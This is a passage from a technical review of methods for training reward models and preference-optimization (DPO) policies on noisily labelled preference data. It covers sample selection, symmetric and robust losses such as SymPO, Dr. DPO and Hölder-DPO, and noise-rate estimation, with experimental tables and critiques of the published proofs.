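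Precision, the share of flagged pairs that are flipped, measures how well the losses identify flipped pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss after training. Precision was 83% for CRM and 78% for a plain reward model, against 40% for random guessing. Out of 100 pairs, CRM would flag about 33 of the 40 flipped ones and 7 of the 60 correct ones, while the plain model would flag about 31 and 9. Adding CRM's second model therefore catches about two more flipped pairs per hundred. The plain model's result is good evidence that the early-learning effect also occurs in reward models, at least for random flips.

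CRM is also sensitive to the share dropped. With 40% of the pairs flipped, RewardBench accuracy was 74.4% when the models dropped 30% of each batch, but 69.8% when they dropped either 10% or 40%. Dropping a share equal to the noise rate was therefore too much here, though it was too little on MNIST. The shares used for the 0% and 40% conditions are the ones that scored best on RewardBench, so those results may be inflated. To estimate the noise rate in real datasets, Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger language model relabel a random 5% of the pairs.

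### Whether two models from the same base err independently

The two networks in Co-teaching start with entirely different random weights. But two reward models built on the same language model usually start with the same pretrained weights and differ only in a small new output layer, so there is less reason to expect them to make different mistakes.

The problem is worse in the DPO version of CRM, where Zhang and colleagues start all the policies (the language models in training) from the same fine-tuned model. Identical policies trained on the same batches would select the same pairs and receive the same updates, so they would stay identical unless something else, such as random dropout or tie-breaking, made them diverge. The curriculum can't help at first either, because all the margins are zero at its first ranking.

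In the published results, the win rates of the two DPO policies differ by at most four points on 300 prompts, a gap that chance could produce. CRM still averaged a 76.3% win rate over three tasks and three noise levels, counting ties as half a win, against 71.6% for rDPO, the best of the other methods. The gain is useful, but it is unclear how much of it depends on differences in what the two policies learned from the data.

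Pairing models from different families is a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama and Qwen models on the unflipped data:

| Pairing | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3B with Llama-3B | 77.6% |
| Qwen-3B with Qwen-3B | 77.2% |
| Llama-3B with Qwen-3B | 78.8% |
| Llama-8B with Llama-8B | 81.2% |
| Qwen-7B with Qwen-7B | 86.2% |
| Llama-8B with Qwen-7B | 85.1% |

Pairing models from different families does not consistently help. The small mixed pairing beats both same-family pairings by a little over a point, but the large one scores a point below a pairing of two Qwen models. Either sharing a base model does little to weaken the exchange, or models from different families make much the same mistakes because they learn from the same labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often both models keep the same flipped pair, which would distinguish these explanations.

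The exchange does more than average out two models' errors. An ensemble of two independently trained reward models scored 68.8% on the unflipped data, below either CRM model alone (76.4% and 77.6%). Two Qwen-3B models trained with CRM also outscored a single Qwen-7B, 77.2% to 73.0%, with similar computation (2.6 and 2.3 times that of one Qwen-3B, respectively).

### Three networks and a few demonstrations

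*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) extends the exchange to three reward networks for simulated robot arms. The annotator compares two short clips of the robot's behaviour. The networks are arranged in a ring, and each passes the 60% of pairs on which its loss is lowest to the next. They start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so they are more likely to disagree than two copies of a pretrained model.

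Huang and colleagues use one to three expert demonstrations, which contain no flipped preference labels. They first train the robot's controller to imitate these demonstrations, then keep mixing them into its training.

In the main tests, a program labelled each pair from the true reward, and Huang and colleagues then flipped between 20% and 40% of the labels. On a button-pressing task with 40% flips, the robot failed completely without protection. It succeeded in about 40% of attempts with the three networks alone, and in about 90% when also given a single demonstration. A demonstration without the filtering was not enough for good performance. On a harder task that uses a hammer, networks that filtered by their own loss did better than no filtering but worse than the ring, so self-selection helped here despite the risk of confirmation bias.

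With 40% flips on the hammer task, about 80% of the labels that the networks trained on were correct. So out of 100 pairs, the ring keeps about 48 correct and 12 flipped, and discards about 12 correct and 28 flipped. TREND keeps 60% of pairs at every noise level, so it doesn't take the noise rate as an input, but 60% is the right share only when 40% of the labels are wrong. At 20% flips, even a perfect filter with this keep rate would discard 20 correct pairs out of 100.

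These conditions favour small-loss selection, because every label agreed with the true reward before the flips. Huang and colleagues also tried labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that can interpret images. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, but TREND still succeeded in about 90% of attempts. A baseline without filtering succeeded in 20%, or 40% when given one demonstration. This is better evidence than results with random flips, because Gemini made the errors itself. On the other two tasks, where up to half of the labels were wrong, both TREND and the baseline struggled. When half the labels are wrong, the shared patterns no longer favour the right answer.

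### Selection by optimal transport

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar texts instead of using a second model. Each example is a prompt with a single answer and a label of good or bad. A frozen reward model converts the text into a list of numbers, z, such that similar texts have similar numbers. The cost of matching the label r_i of text i to the predicted score r̂_j of text j is

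C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j)

The first term is the distance between the texts and the second is the prediction loss. Ordinary optimal transport matches every label in full to one or more predictions, dividing the label's weight among them so that the overall sum of the two terms is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the total weight and leaves out the matches with the largest sums. If a text has the label "bad" but similar texts all have high predicted scores, any match has a large sum, because the nearby predictions disagree with the label and the others belong to distant texts. The label therefore tends to remain unmatched, and the training step ignores it.

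Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error on unmodified test data:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching barely improves on plain training. ILDE, an image-classification method that estimates a distribution over labels for each example, comes close to SelectiveRM.

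The setup may have put Co-teaching at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues trained only a small three-layer network on top of the frozen reward model, so both Co-teaching networks received identical features and were less likely to make different errors. They also stopped training when validation results stopped improving, which reduces memorisation even in plain training. The table is therefore weak evidence about Co-teaching with full-sized reward models, but it does show that the method's large gains on images don't always carry over to text.

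Leaving labels unmatched accounts for most of SelectiveRM's advantage on HelpSteer. Without the distance term, the error was 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the full method. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to tune Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 0.745 with SelectiveRM and 0.727 with plain training.

Comparing a label with predictions for similar texts gives some protection against confirmation bias, since selection no longer depends only on the model's prediction for the text itself. But the other predictions come from the same model. If annotators overrate long answers throughout the dataset, similar long answers will have similarly wrong labels, which will count as consistent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clean labels are more consistent with similar texts than wrong labels are.

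SelectiveRM also needs an estimate of the noise rate to set κ. The error was lowest when κ was close to one minus the true noise rate, which Pan and colleagues estimate with Cleanlab. When Cleanlab's estimate is too high, as it probably is for HH-RLHF, SelectiveRM would discard many correct labels.

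## Loss functions with the same minimum at every noise rate

Small-loss selection has to decide which pairs to drop and how many. A symmetric loss makes neither decision, because it uses every pair and relies on random flips leaving its minimum in place. A loss ℓ(z), where z is the margin, is symmetric if

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for every z and some constant K. A flip reverses the sign of a pair's margin, so it changes the pair's loss from ℓ(z) to K − ℓ(z). Let R be a model's average loss on clean labels. If random flips affect a share η of the labels, the expected average becomes

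R_η = (1 − η)R + η(K − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηK

As long as η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive, so the model with the lowest R also has the lowest R_η. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry proved this for binary classification in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014).

The flips still make good and bad models harder to tell apart. With K = 1 and η = 0.4, clean losses of 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.44 and 0.46. The gap shrinks to a fifth, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many pairs. rDPO needs more pairs by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2η)². Applying its correction to a symmetric loss gives (ℓ(z) − εK)/(1 − 2ε), which is the same loss shifted and rescaled, so the value of ε doesn't change where the minimum is.

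DPO's logistic loss is not symmetric. The values of −log σ(g) and −log σ(−g) add up to 1.39 at g = 0 but to 4.04 at g = 4. The sigmoid loss, σ(−g), is symmetric because σ(−g) + σ(g) = 1. Its gradient weight is σ(g)σ(−g), which shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label:

| Margin g | Weight under DPO | Weight under sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
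| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the earlier example with 20% flipped labels, the flipped pairs supply 84% of the total weight under DPO but only 9% under the sigmoid loss.

### Symmetric Preference Optimization

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, treat reward learning as binary classification. The input is an ordered pair of answers, the label is +1 if the annotator prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and the classifier's score is the difference between the two rewards. Any classification loss can then replace the logistic one. Their method, Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), computes the score from the language model's probabilities, as DPO does, and applies a symmetric loss. They tested three:

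- the sigmoid loss, σ(−g)
- the ramp loss, which is ½ − g/2, held between 0 and 1
- the unhinged loss, 1 − g

Annotators may err more often in one direction than in the other. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of an annotator who favours answers from GPT-4 over answers from GPT-3 regardless of quality. In ordinary classification, Ghosh and colleagues handle unequal flip rates by reweighting the loss, which requires knowing both rates. Nishimori and colleagues argue that preference pairs don't need this. Swapping the two answers reverses both the label and the sign of the score, so the loss stays the same. One can therefore imagine swapping a random half of the pairs, which merges the two flip rates into one:

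πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂

Here π is the share of pairs whose first answer is truly preferred, ε₁ is the flip rate for those pairs, and ε₂ is the flip rate for the rest. With π = 0.8, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.5, the combined flip rate is 10%.

This argument works for a bias towards a position, such as a habit of picking the first answer, if the order is random. It fails for the bias towards GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4's answer always comes first, annotators truly prefer it 20% of the time on a certain kind of pair, and 40% of the labels that should go against it are flipped. It then wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the labels. The formula gives a flip rate of 32% for these pairs, well below one half, yet the labels reverse the true majority preference, and reordering the answers cannot restore it. The same reversal occurs wherever the true preference for GPT-4's answer is between 17% and 50%.

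### What the ranking guarantee covers

Nishimori and colleagues also prove that, under random label flips, the model at the minimum has a higher average true reward than the reference model. At the minimum of any common symmetric loss, the reward implied by the model ranks answers in the same order as the true reward, so the ratio π_θ/π_ref is higher for better answers. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance between this ratio and the true reward over the reference model's answers. This covariance is positive because the two rise together. The proof assumes that the data cover every pair and that majority preferences follow a single true reward. It does not show how large the improvement is.

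A model trained with the logistic loss can often have the same guarantee. Random flips weaken the majority preference for a pair without reversing it, so a model that can give each pair its own probability still ranks the pair correctly. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2021) proves the equivalent result for classification. In a small demonstration in the paper, a network trained with early stopping reached 98.4% accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped and 99.2% with clean labels. Olmin and Lindsten see no theoretical reason to expect better accuracy from a symmetric loss.

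Preference models are more restricted, however, because their margins must be differences between rewards. Suppose four answers A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2.5, 0 and 1.25, and nearly all the comparisons are A with C, B with D, and D with C. With 20% random flips, A beats C in 77% of the labels, while B beats D and D beats C in 67% each. Fitting these percentages with the logistic loss places A 1.22 above C and B 1.38 above C, so B wrongly ranks above A. The flips compress one large gap more than two small ones, and a few direct comparisons between A and B would not outweigh this. The symmetric losses, whose minimum the flips do not move, can still satisfy all the comparisons at once.

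Preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model only if their log-odds are consistent around every triangle of answers. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills and Li, 2026) bounds DPO's excess loss partly by the size of the inconsistency, called the "triangle-curl". Random flips can create this inconsistency even when the true preferences have none.

### Experiments with SymPO

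For a controlled test, Nishimori and colleagues paired MNIST images of handwritten digits, used the digit as the reward, and drew labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of these labels favour the smaller digit before any flips. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs and measured how often the model picked the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs:

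| Labels flipped | Logistic loss | Sigmoid loss | Ramp loss | Unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 61.6% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses are clearly better, and the logistic model's steep decline looks more like memorisation of individual labels over 100 epochs than an effect of the theorem. The theorem probably doesn't explain the difference because it concerns the minimum of the average loss over unlimited data, where the logistic loss would also rank most of these pairs correctly.

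Olmin and Lindsten tested this kind of resistance by training small networks to classify MNIST digits with mean absolute error, another symmetric loss, after corrupting 30% or 50% of the labels. Networks that started from random weights stayed accurate on clean test images. When the starting weights had already overfitted under cross-entropy, the networks remained overfitted and reached a lower training loss than those with random starts. The randomly started networks must therefore have become stuck in local minima, and they resisted the wrong labels because they failed to find the minimum of the training loss.

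A theory of noisy preference training therefore needs to track the model over a limited number of training steps. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li) does this for DPO and several related losses. It describes how generalisation declines as the noise rate rises and how this depends on the number of samples.

For their language-model test, Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates:

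| Loss | HH-RLHF, 0% flipped | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO with the true rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss without its filter | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 points on UltraFeedback. More than half of each lead appears even without added flips, perhaps because the published labels contain errors or because the sigmoid loss suits a short training run. ROPO's loss, a mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses, scores close to the pure sigmoid loss. The ten random seeds behind each result vary only the generated answers, so they don't show how much results would change if training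 were repeated.

The rDPO result deserves little weight because Nishimori and colleagues print a formula that adds the reverse loss, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues subtract it, and it is unclear which version produced the result. The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), claims "competitive or higher performance" than existing robust methods when noise is high, which fairly describes these results.

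### The loss of preference strength

A minimum that stays the same at every noise rate cannot show how strong a preference is. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers. The expected sigmoid loss on this pair is

0.6σ(−g) + 0.4σ(g) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(−g)

which keeps falling as g grows. An unrestricted model therefore moves towards a 100% preference for the first answer, whereas the logistic loss stops at 60%, a margin of 0.41. Liang and colleagues prove the same all-or-nothing result for the sigmoid part of ROPO's loss. The ramp loss needs to go no further than a margin of 1, but that margin is the same whether 60% or 99% of people prefer the answer.

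In preference optimization, the margin g also controls how far the model moves from the reference, because training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the other by e^(g/β). For the 60/40 pair with β = 0.1, the logistic loss multiplies them by about 58. Under the sigmoid loss, this factor has no limit for any β, so β no longer limits how far the model moves at the minimum. The model would give only its top-ranked answer to each prompt, which reduces variety and means that the 40% who preferred the other answer would never get it.

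The usual reply is that only the ranking matters, because a user typically sees one answer, and the better answer is still better even if only a small majority prefers it. This is convincing for factual questions and for choosing the best of several generated answers. It is less convincing for questions of taste. It is also less convincing when developers add a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward, because the sum depends on the size of each.

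This problem is smaller in practice because training rarely gets close to the minimum. The average gradient pushing up the margin g of a pair with true preference P is (2P − 1)σ(g)σ(−g), so a 60% preference initially gets a quarter of the gradient of a 90% preference. Random label flips reduce both gradients by the same factor, so after a short run, stronger preferences should still tend to have larger margins.

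### When flips depend on the pair

The theorem assumes one flip rate for all pairs. If the rate varies but stays below one half for every pair, the majority preference for each pair is unchanged, and an unrestricted model still learns the right ranking. A restricted model may have to misrank some pairs to rank others correctly, and uneven flip rates distort this trade-off by reducing the influence of the noisier pairs.

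Ghosh and colleagues show that if the best possible clean loss is L and the highest flip rate is η_max, a model trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most L/(1 − 2η_max), which is 5L when η_max = 40%. This bound is useful when the classes are nearly separable, so that L is close to zero, but ordinary variation in preferences makes L large. In the data of Aouad and colleagues, where a third of the labels went against the reward ranking even without any flips, L for the sigmoid loss would be about 0.34. At η_max = 40%, the bound would then be 1.7, which is above the sigmoid loss's upper limit of 1.

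The guarantee fails completely when flips exceed one half on some identifiable kind of pair. The earlier example of long wrong answers set against short right ones is such a case. With a true preference of 90% for the right answer on every pair, the two losses compare as follows:

| Kind of pair | Share of data | Flip rate | Labels for the right answer | Logistic loss learns | Sigmoid loss learns |
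|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Long wrong answer, short right one | 10% | 60% | 42% | 42% | 0% |

Although the overall noise rate is only 15%, a model trained with either loss learns the wrong preference on the misleading pairs, and the sigmoid loss also pushes it to maximum confidence in that preference. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real flips often depend on the pair. Their example is similar answers that annotators confuse, which is a milder case because confusion alone should not push the flip rate above one half.

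### Slow training and compromises

The sigmoid loss can also be slow to learn from correct labels. At a margin of −4, its gradient weight is about one fiftieth of DPO's, whether the label is wrong or the pair is correctly labeled but difficult. According to Ghosh and colleagues' theory, a steeper sigmoid helps with uneven flip rates, but it also widens the flat regions where a pair has almost no influence.

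A convex loss would avoid these flat regions, but a symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line. Symmetry requires ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z), and if ℓ is convex, the right side is concave, so the two sides can be equal only if neither curves. The unhinged loss is a straight line, so it gives every pair the same weight at every margin, and training never concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong. This may be why it reached only 77.7% on the unflipped MNIST pairs.

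SymPO's language-model runs show no sign of slow training. Every pair starts at margin 0, where the sigmoid loss gives it the largest weight. The model can already write reasonable answers, so it has much less to learn than an image classifier with random weights.

Researchers in image classification have therefore looked for losses between the two extremes. Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu introduced generalized cross-entropy in 2018. For a preference pair it becomes

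L_q = (1 − σ(g)^q)/q

As q approaches 0, this becomes the logistic loss, and at q = 1 it is the sigmoid loss. The gradient weight is σ(g)^q · σ(−g). Minimising the expected loss raises the odds in the labels to the power 1/(1 − q):

| q | 60% preference, no flips | 60% preference, 20% flips | 90% preference, no flips | 90% preference, 20% flips | Weight at margin −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (logistic) | 60% | 56% | 90% | 74% | 0.98 |
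| 0.5 | 69% | 62% | 99% | 89% | 0.13 |
| 1 (sigmoid) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.02 |

At q = 0.5, the model keeps some information about the strength of preferences and nearly recovers the true preferences when 20% of labels are flipped, but it exaggerates them when none are. For pairs close to 50/50, setting q = 2η cancels the effect of random flips almost exactly. Choosing a constant q is therefore much like assuming a noise rate, and the minimum again depends on η.

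Another compromise adds reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction, to the ordinary loss. For two classes, the reverse term is proportional to the sigmoid loss, so the sum has the same form as ROPO's mixture. *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* adapts the idea to the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, where a reward model's mistakes have an effect similar to that of wrong labels. Despite the title, the combined loss is not symmetric in the sense of adding up to a constant over the possible labels, so the theorem does not apply to it.

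## Loss functions that ignore extreme disagreement

The sigmoid loss gives almost no weight to a pair once the model's prediction strongly contradicts its label. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin, describes this behaviour with the influence function. This is the rate at which the fitted parameters change as the share δ of bad points mixed into clean data rises from zero.

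The mean of a list of numbers has unbounded influence, because moving one number further out always moves the mean. The median has bounded influence, because a number far above the middle has the same effect however far out it lies. When an estimate has redescending influence, a number's effect falls back to zero as it moves away from the rest, so the estimate ignores a number that is far enough out.

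For a model that minimises an average loss, the influence of a bad pair is −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that pair and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss on clean data. H does not depend on the bad pair, so the pair affects the influence only through its gradient, which is the gradient weight times a difference between two gradients of log-probabilities. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that this difference stays bounded. The influence then redescends if the gradient weight goes to zero as the margin g goes to minus infinity.

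DPO's weight σ(−g) instead approaches 1 as the margin g becomes very negative, so its influence is bounded but does not fall back towards zero. The corresponding limit is 1 − ε for cDPO and (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, or 0.8 and 1.33 at ε = 0.2. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss to pull every margin towards a fixed target. Its weight grows with the distance from the target, so its influence is unbounded.

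### Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues derive Dr. DPO from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on reweighted versions of its data. The usual form chooses the reweighting with the highest loss, within some distance of the original data, so that the model still performs well if later data differ. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to populations whose preferences differ from those in the training set. The usual form would make flipped labels more harmful, because flipped pairs tend to have the highest losses and would gain weight.

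Dr. DPO instead looks for the reweighted dataset O′ that maximises the average of log σ(g), with a limit on how far O′ may differ from the recorded data. Since log σ(g) is the loss with its sign reversed, O′ is the reweighting within that limit that the model fits best. In an example from Wu and colleagues, two pairs with log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0 receive weights of about 2 and 0, which raises the total from −1.1 to −0.2. The reweighting therefore improves the fit, although Wu and colleagues call it a worst case.

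If the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, sets the distance, the solution has a closed form:

L = −β′ log E[exp(log σ(g)/β′)]

The average E runs over the dataset, or over a batch in practice. The exponential is just σ(g)^(1/β′), whose derivative with respect to g is (1/β′) · σ(g)^(1/β′) · σ(−g). Applying the chain rule to the logarithm cancels β′ and puts the batch average in the denominator, so pair i gets the gradient weight

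w_i · σ(−g_i), where w_i = σ(g_i)^(1/β′) / (average of σ(g_j)^(1/β′) over the batch)

At the default β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss is −log of the average σ(g), while the average sigmoid loss is 1 minus that average. Over a full dataset, the same model therefore minimizes both, and Dr. DPO differs from the sigmoid loss only in the size of its training steps. For other values of β′, Dr. DPO corresponds in the same way to generalized cross-entropy with q = 1/β′, so β′ = 2 gives the compromise at q = 0.5.

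At β′ = 0.5, q is 2, and the minimum is all-or-nothing again. The result also begins to depend on where training starts. If y₁ wins 74% of the labels on one kind of pair, training pushes the model towards y₁ only while the model gives y₁ a probability above 26%. Below that, the labels for y₁ have lost so much weight that the minority labels outweigh them. DPO training starts at 50%, so this should be rare unless training on other pairs pushes the probability below 26%.

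Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on HH-RLHF. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs on which the model agrees with the label, and the win rate compares the model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, with GPT-4 as judge:

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
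| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The accuracy gains are consistent but modest. Dr. DPO leads DPO by 3.6 points with 40% of the labels flipped, but most of that lead (2.6 points) is present with no added flips. The sigmoid loss behaved similarly in the SymPO experiments, as expected from the algebra. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rises by five points when 40% of the labels are flipped, even though its accuracy falls by seven. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so some of its 12.7-point win-rate lead over DPO is probably due to chance or a quirk of the judge.

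The same experiment shows that influence predicts performance poorly. With 30% of the labels flipped, IPO reached 61.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for DPO, 60.6% for rDPO and 62.7% for Dr. DPO. IPO has unbounded influence, but its target keeps margins small, so few pairs become extreme.

Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ falls as the noise rate rises, and recommend a default of 1. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) object that Dr. DPO gives one weight to a whole pair. A rejected answer may contain sound reasoning steps and a preferred one may contain small errors, so their method weights individual tokens (the word fragments a language model works with).

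### Hölder-DPO

DPO can also be seen as fitting the model's probabilities σ(g) to the distribution of the recorded labels, with the KL divergence as the measure of fit. That divergence contains log σ(g), which falls without limit as a label becomes less probable under the model, so a few improbable labels can dominate the fit. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with a Hölder divergence, from a family that uses powers σ(g)^γ in place of the logarithm. The member they chose, the density power divergence, leads to this objective:

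γ · ∫σ(g)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) · E[σ(g)^γ]

The average E runs over the recorded labels, and the integral runs over all the labels that could have been recorded. The integral does not depend on which label an annotator recorded, so it adds nothing to a flipped pair's influence. The derivative of σ(g)^γ is γ · σ(g)^γ · σ(−g), which is DPO's weight, σ(−g), multiplied by γ · σ(g)^γ. With γ = 2, the factor σ(g)^γ is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.0003 at a margin of −4. It goes to zero as the margin becomes more negative, so Hölder-DPO's influence redescends.

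The same factor appears in Dr. DPO, with 1/β′ in place of γ.

The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues actually train with differs from the theory. The integral is intractable over all possible prompts and answers, so they replace it with an average over the recorded pairs. The loss for one pair becomes

γ · σ(g)^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) · σ(g)^γ

and its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ) · σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)². They describe the approximation as coarse, but it also changes what the loss does. At γ = 2, the value in their main experiments, the loss is 2σ(g)³ − 3σ(g)². Its values for a label and for the reversed label always add up to −1, so it is a symmetric loss, and random flips leave its minimum in place for that reason alone. It also shares the sigmoid loss's all-or-nothing minimum, although Fujisawa and colleagues interpret σ(g) after training as an estimate of the clean label distribution.

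At γ = 1, the loss is (1 − σ(g))² − 1, which is squared error minus a constant. A comparison's influence still falls toward zero as the model's prediction moves far from the recorded label, but minimizing the loss reproduces the recorded preference frequencies, as it does for DPO.

### Gradient weights compared

The table omits constant factors and Dr. DPO's batch average, which affect all pairs in a batch equally. The last column compares a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts with one on which the model has no preference.

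| Loss | g = 0 | g = −1 | g = −4 | Weight at −4 relative to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 196% |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 7% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 37% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 7% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.053 | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Hölder-DPO in theory, γ = 2 | 0.13 | 0.053 | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| Hölder-DPO as trained, γ = 2 | 0.063 | 0.039 | 0.0003 | 0.5% |

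Fujisawa and colleagues claim that no earlier alignment method redescends, and they give a proof for Dr. DPO in their appendix, but the table contradicts this claim. Their proof divides a flipped pair's σ(g)^(1/β′) by its average over flipped pairs alone. If there is only one kind of flipped pair, this ratio is always 1, which leaves DPO's weight. But Dr. DPO averages over the whole dataset, and the influence function describes the case where nearly all of the data is clean. The denominator then stays close to its clean value while the numerator goes to zero, so Dr. DPO redescends at every finite β′. The sigmoid loss, which is missing from their list, also redescends.

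The proof does describe a batch that contains only flipped pairs. If all of them have a margin of −4, the batch average equals each pair's own value, and every pair gets DPO's full weight of 0.98. A batch of one pair always gives plain DPO. For their dialogue tests, Fujisawa and colleagues processed pairs in groups of four and combined eight groups per training step. If the code averages within each group and 40% of the labels are flipped, about 2.6% of groups contain no correct pair. This is a small disadvantage for Dr. DPO, and larger groups would remove it.

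A loss can also have redescending influence without having the same minimum at every noise rate, as squared error does. The unhinged loss has the same minimum at every noise rate, even though it gives every pair the same weight at every margin. The influence function describes the effect of the first few bad labels, far fewer than a noise rate of 20% or 40% produces. When the true preference is 90%, an accurate model gives a typical flipped label a probability of 10%, or a margin of −2.2, and most of these losses still assign noticeable weight at that margin.

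### Capping influence instead of removing it

With a redescending loss, the model also stops learning from difficult pairs with correct labels. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore only reduces the influence of high-loss pairs. An earlier version of the paper called the method winsorized DPO (wDPO), after the statistical practice of replacing extreme values with the value at a chosen percentile instead of deleting them.

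In each batch, the method takes a quantile τ of the losses as a threshold. A pair whose loss ℓ exceeds τ gets the new loss

(1 − λ) · ℓ + λ · τ

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how far ℓ exceeds the threshold. If the training step treats λ and τ as constants, the pair's weight becomes (1 − λ) · σ(−g). A limit on the average amount of capping per batch prevents the method from silencing many pairs at once, and it loosens when more margins in the batch are negative or close to zero. At a margin of −4, λ = 0.5 leaves a weight of 0.49. Matching the sigmoid loss would take λ = 0.98.

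Liu and colleagues motivate the cap with a three-epoch DPO run in which a small group of pairs supplied a growing share of each batch's gradient, while accuracy on validation pairs stagnated or fell. On the published labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, their full method's win rate was 12 to 16 points higher than DPO's and 1.3 to 2.5 points higher than Dr. DPO's across four language models. The full method also mixes in the reversed label for a few pairs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the cap.

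### Estimating the share of wrong labels

Fujisawa and colleagues also use the trained model to estimate the noise rate η and to pick out suspect labels. The idea is that a loss that ignores flipped pairs sees only the clean part of the data, which makes up a share 1 − η of the total. If the model is allowed a free scale factor ξ, so that it fits ξσ(g) to the data instead of σ(g), the best ξ should be 1 − η. The procedure has five steps:

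1. Train the model with the Hölder-DPO loss.
2. Compute σ(g), the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, for every training pair.
3. Compute ξ = (average of σ(g)) × (average of σ(g)^γ) / (average of σ(g)^(1+γ)).
4. Take 1 − ξ as the estimate of η.
5. Sort the pairs by σ(g) and flag that share of them, starting from the lowest.

The theory gives only the ratio in step 3, with an integral in the denominator. When an average over the recorded pairs replaces the integral, the ratio cannot be below 1, because σ(g)^γ is at least as large as σ(g)^(1+γ). Fujisawa and colleagues add the first factor to correct this. The result equals the clean share in the ideal case where the model gives probability 0 to every flipped label and 1 to every other label, because the ratio is then 1 and the average of σ(g) is the clean share.

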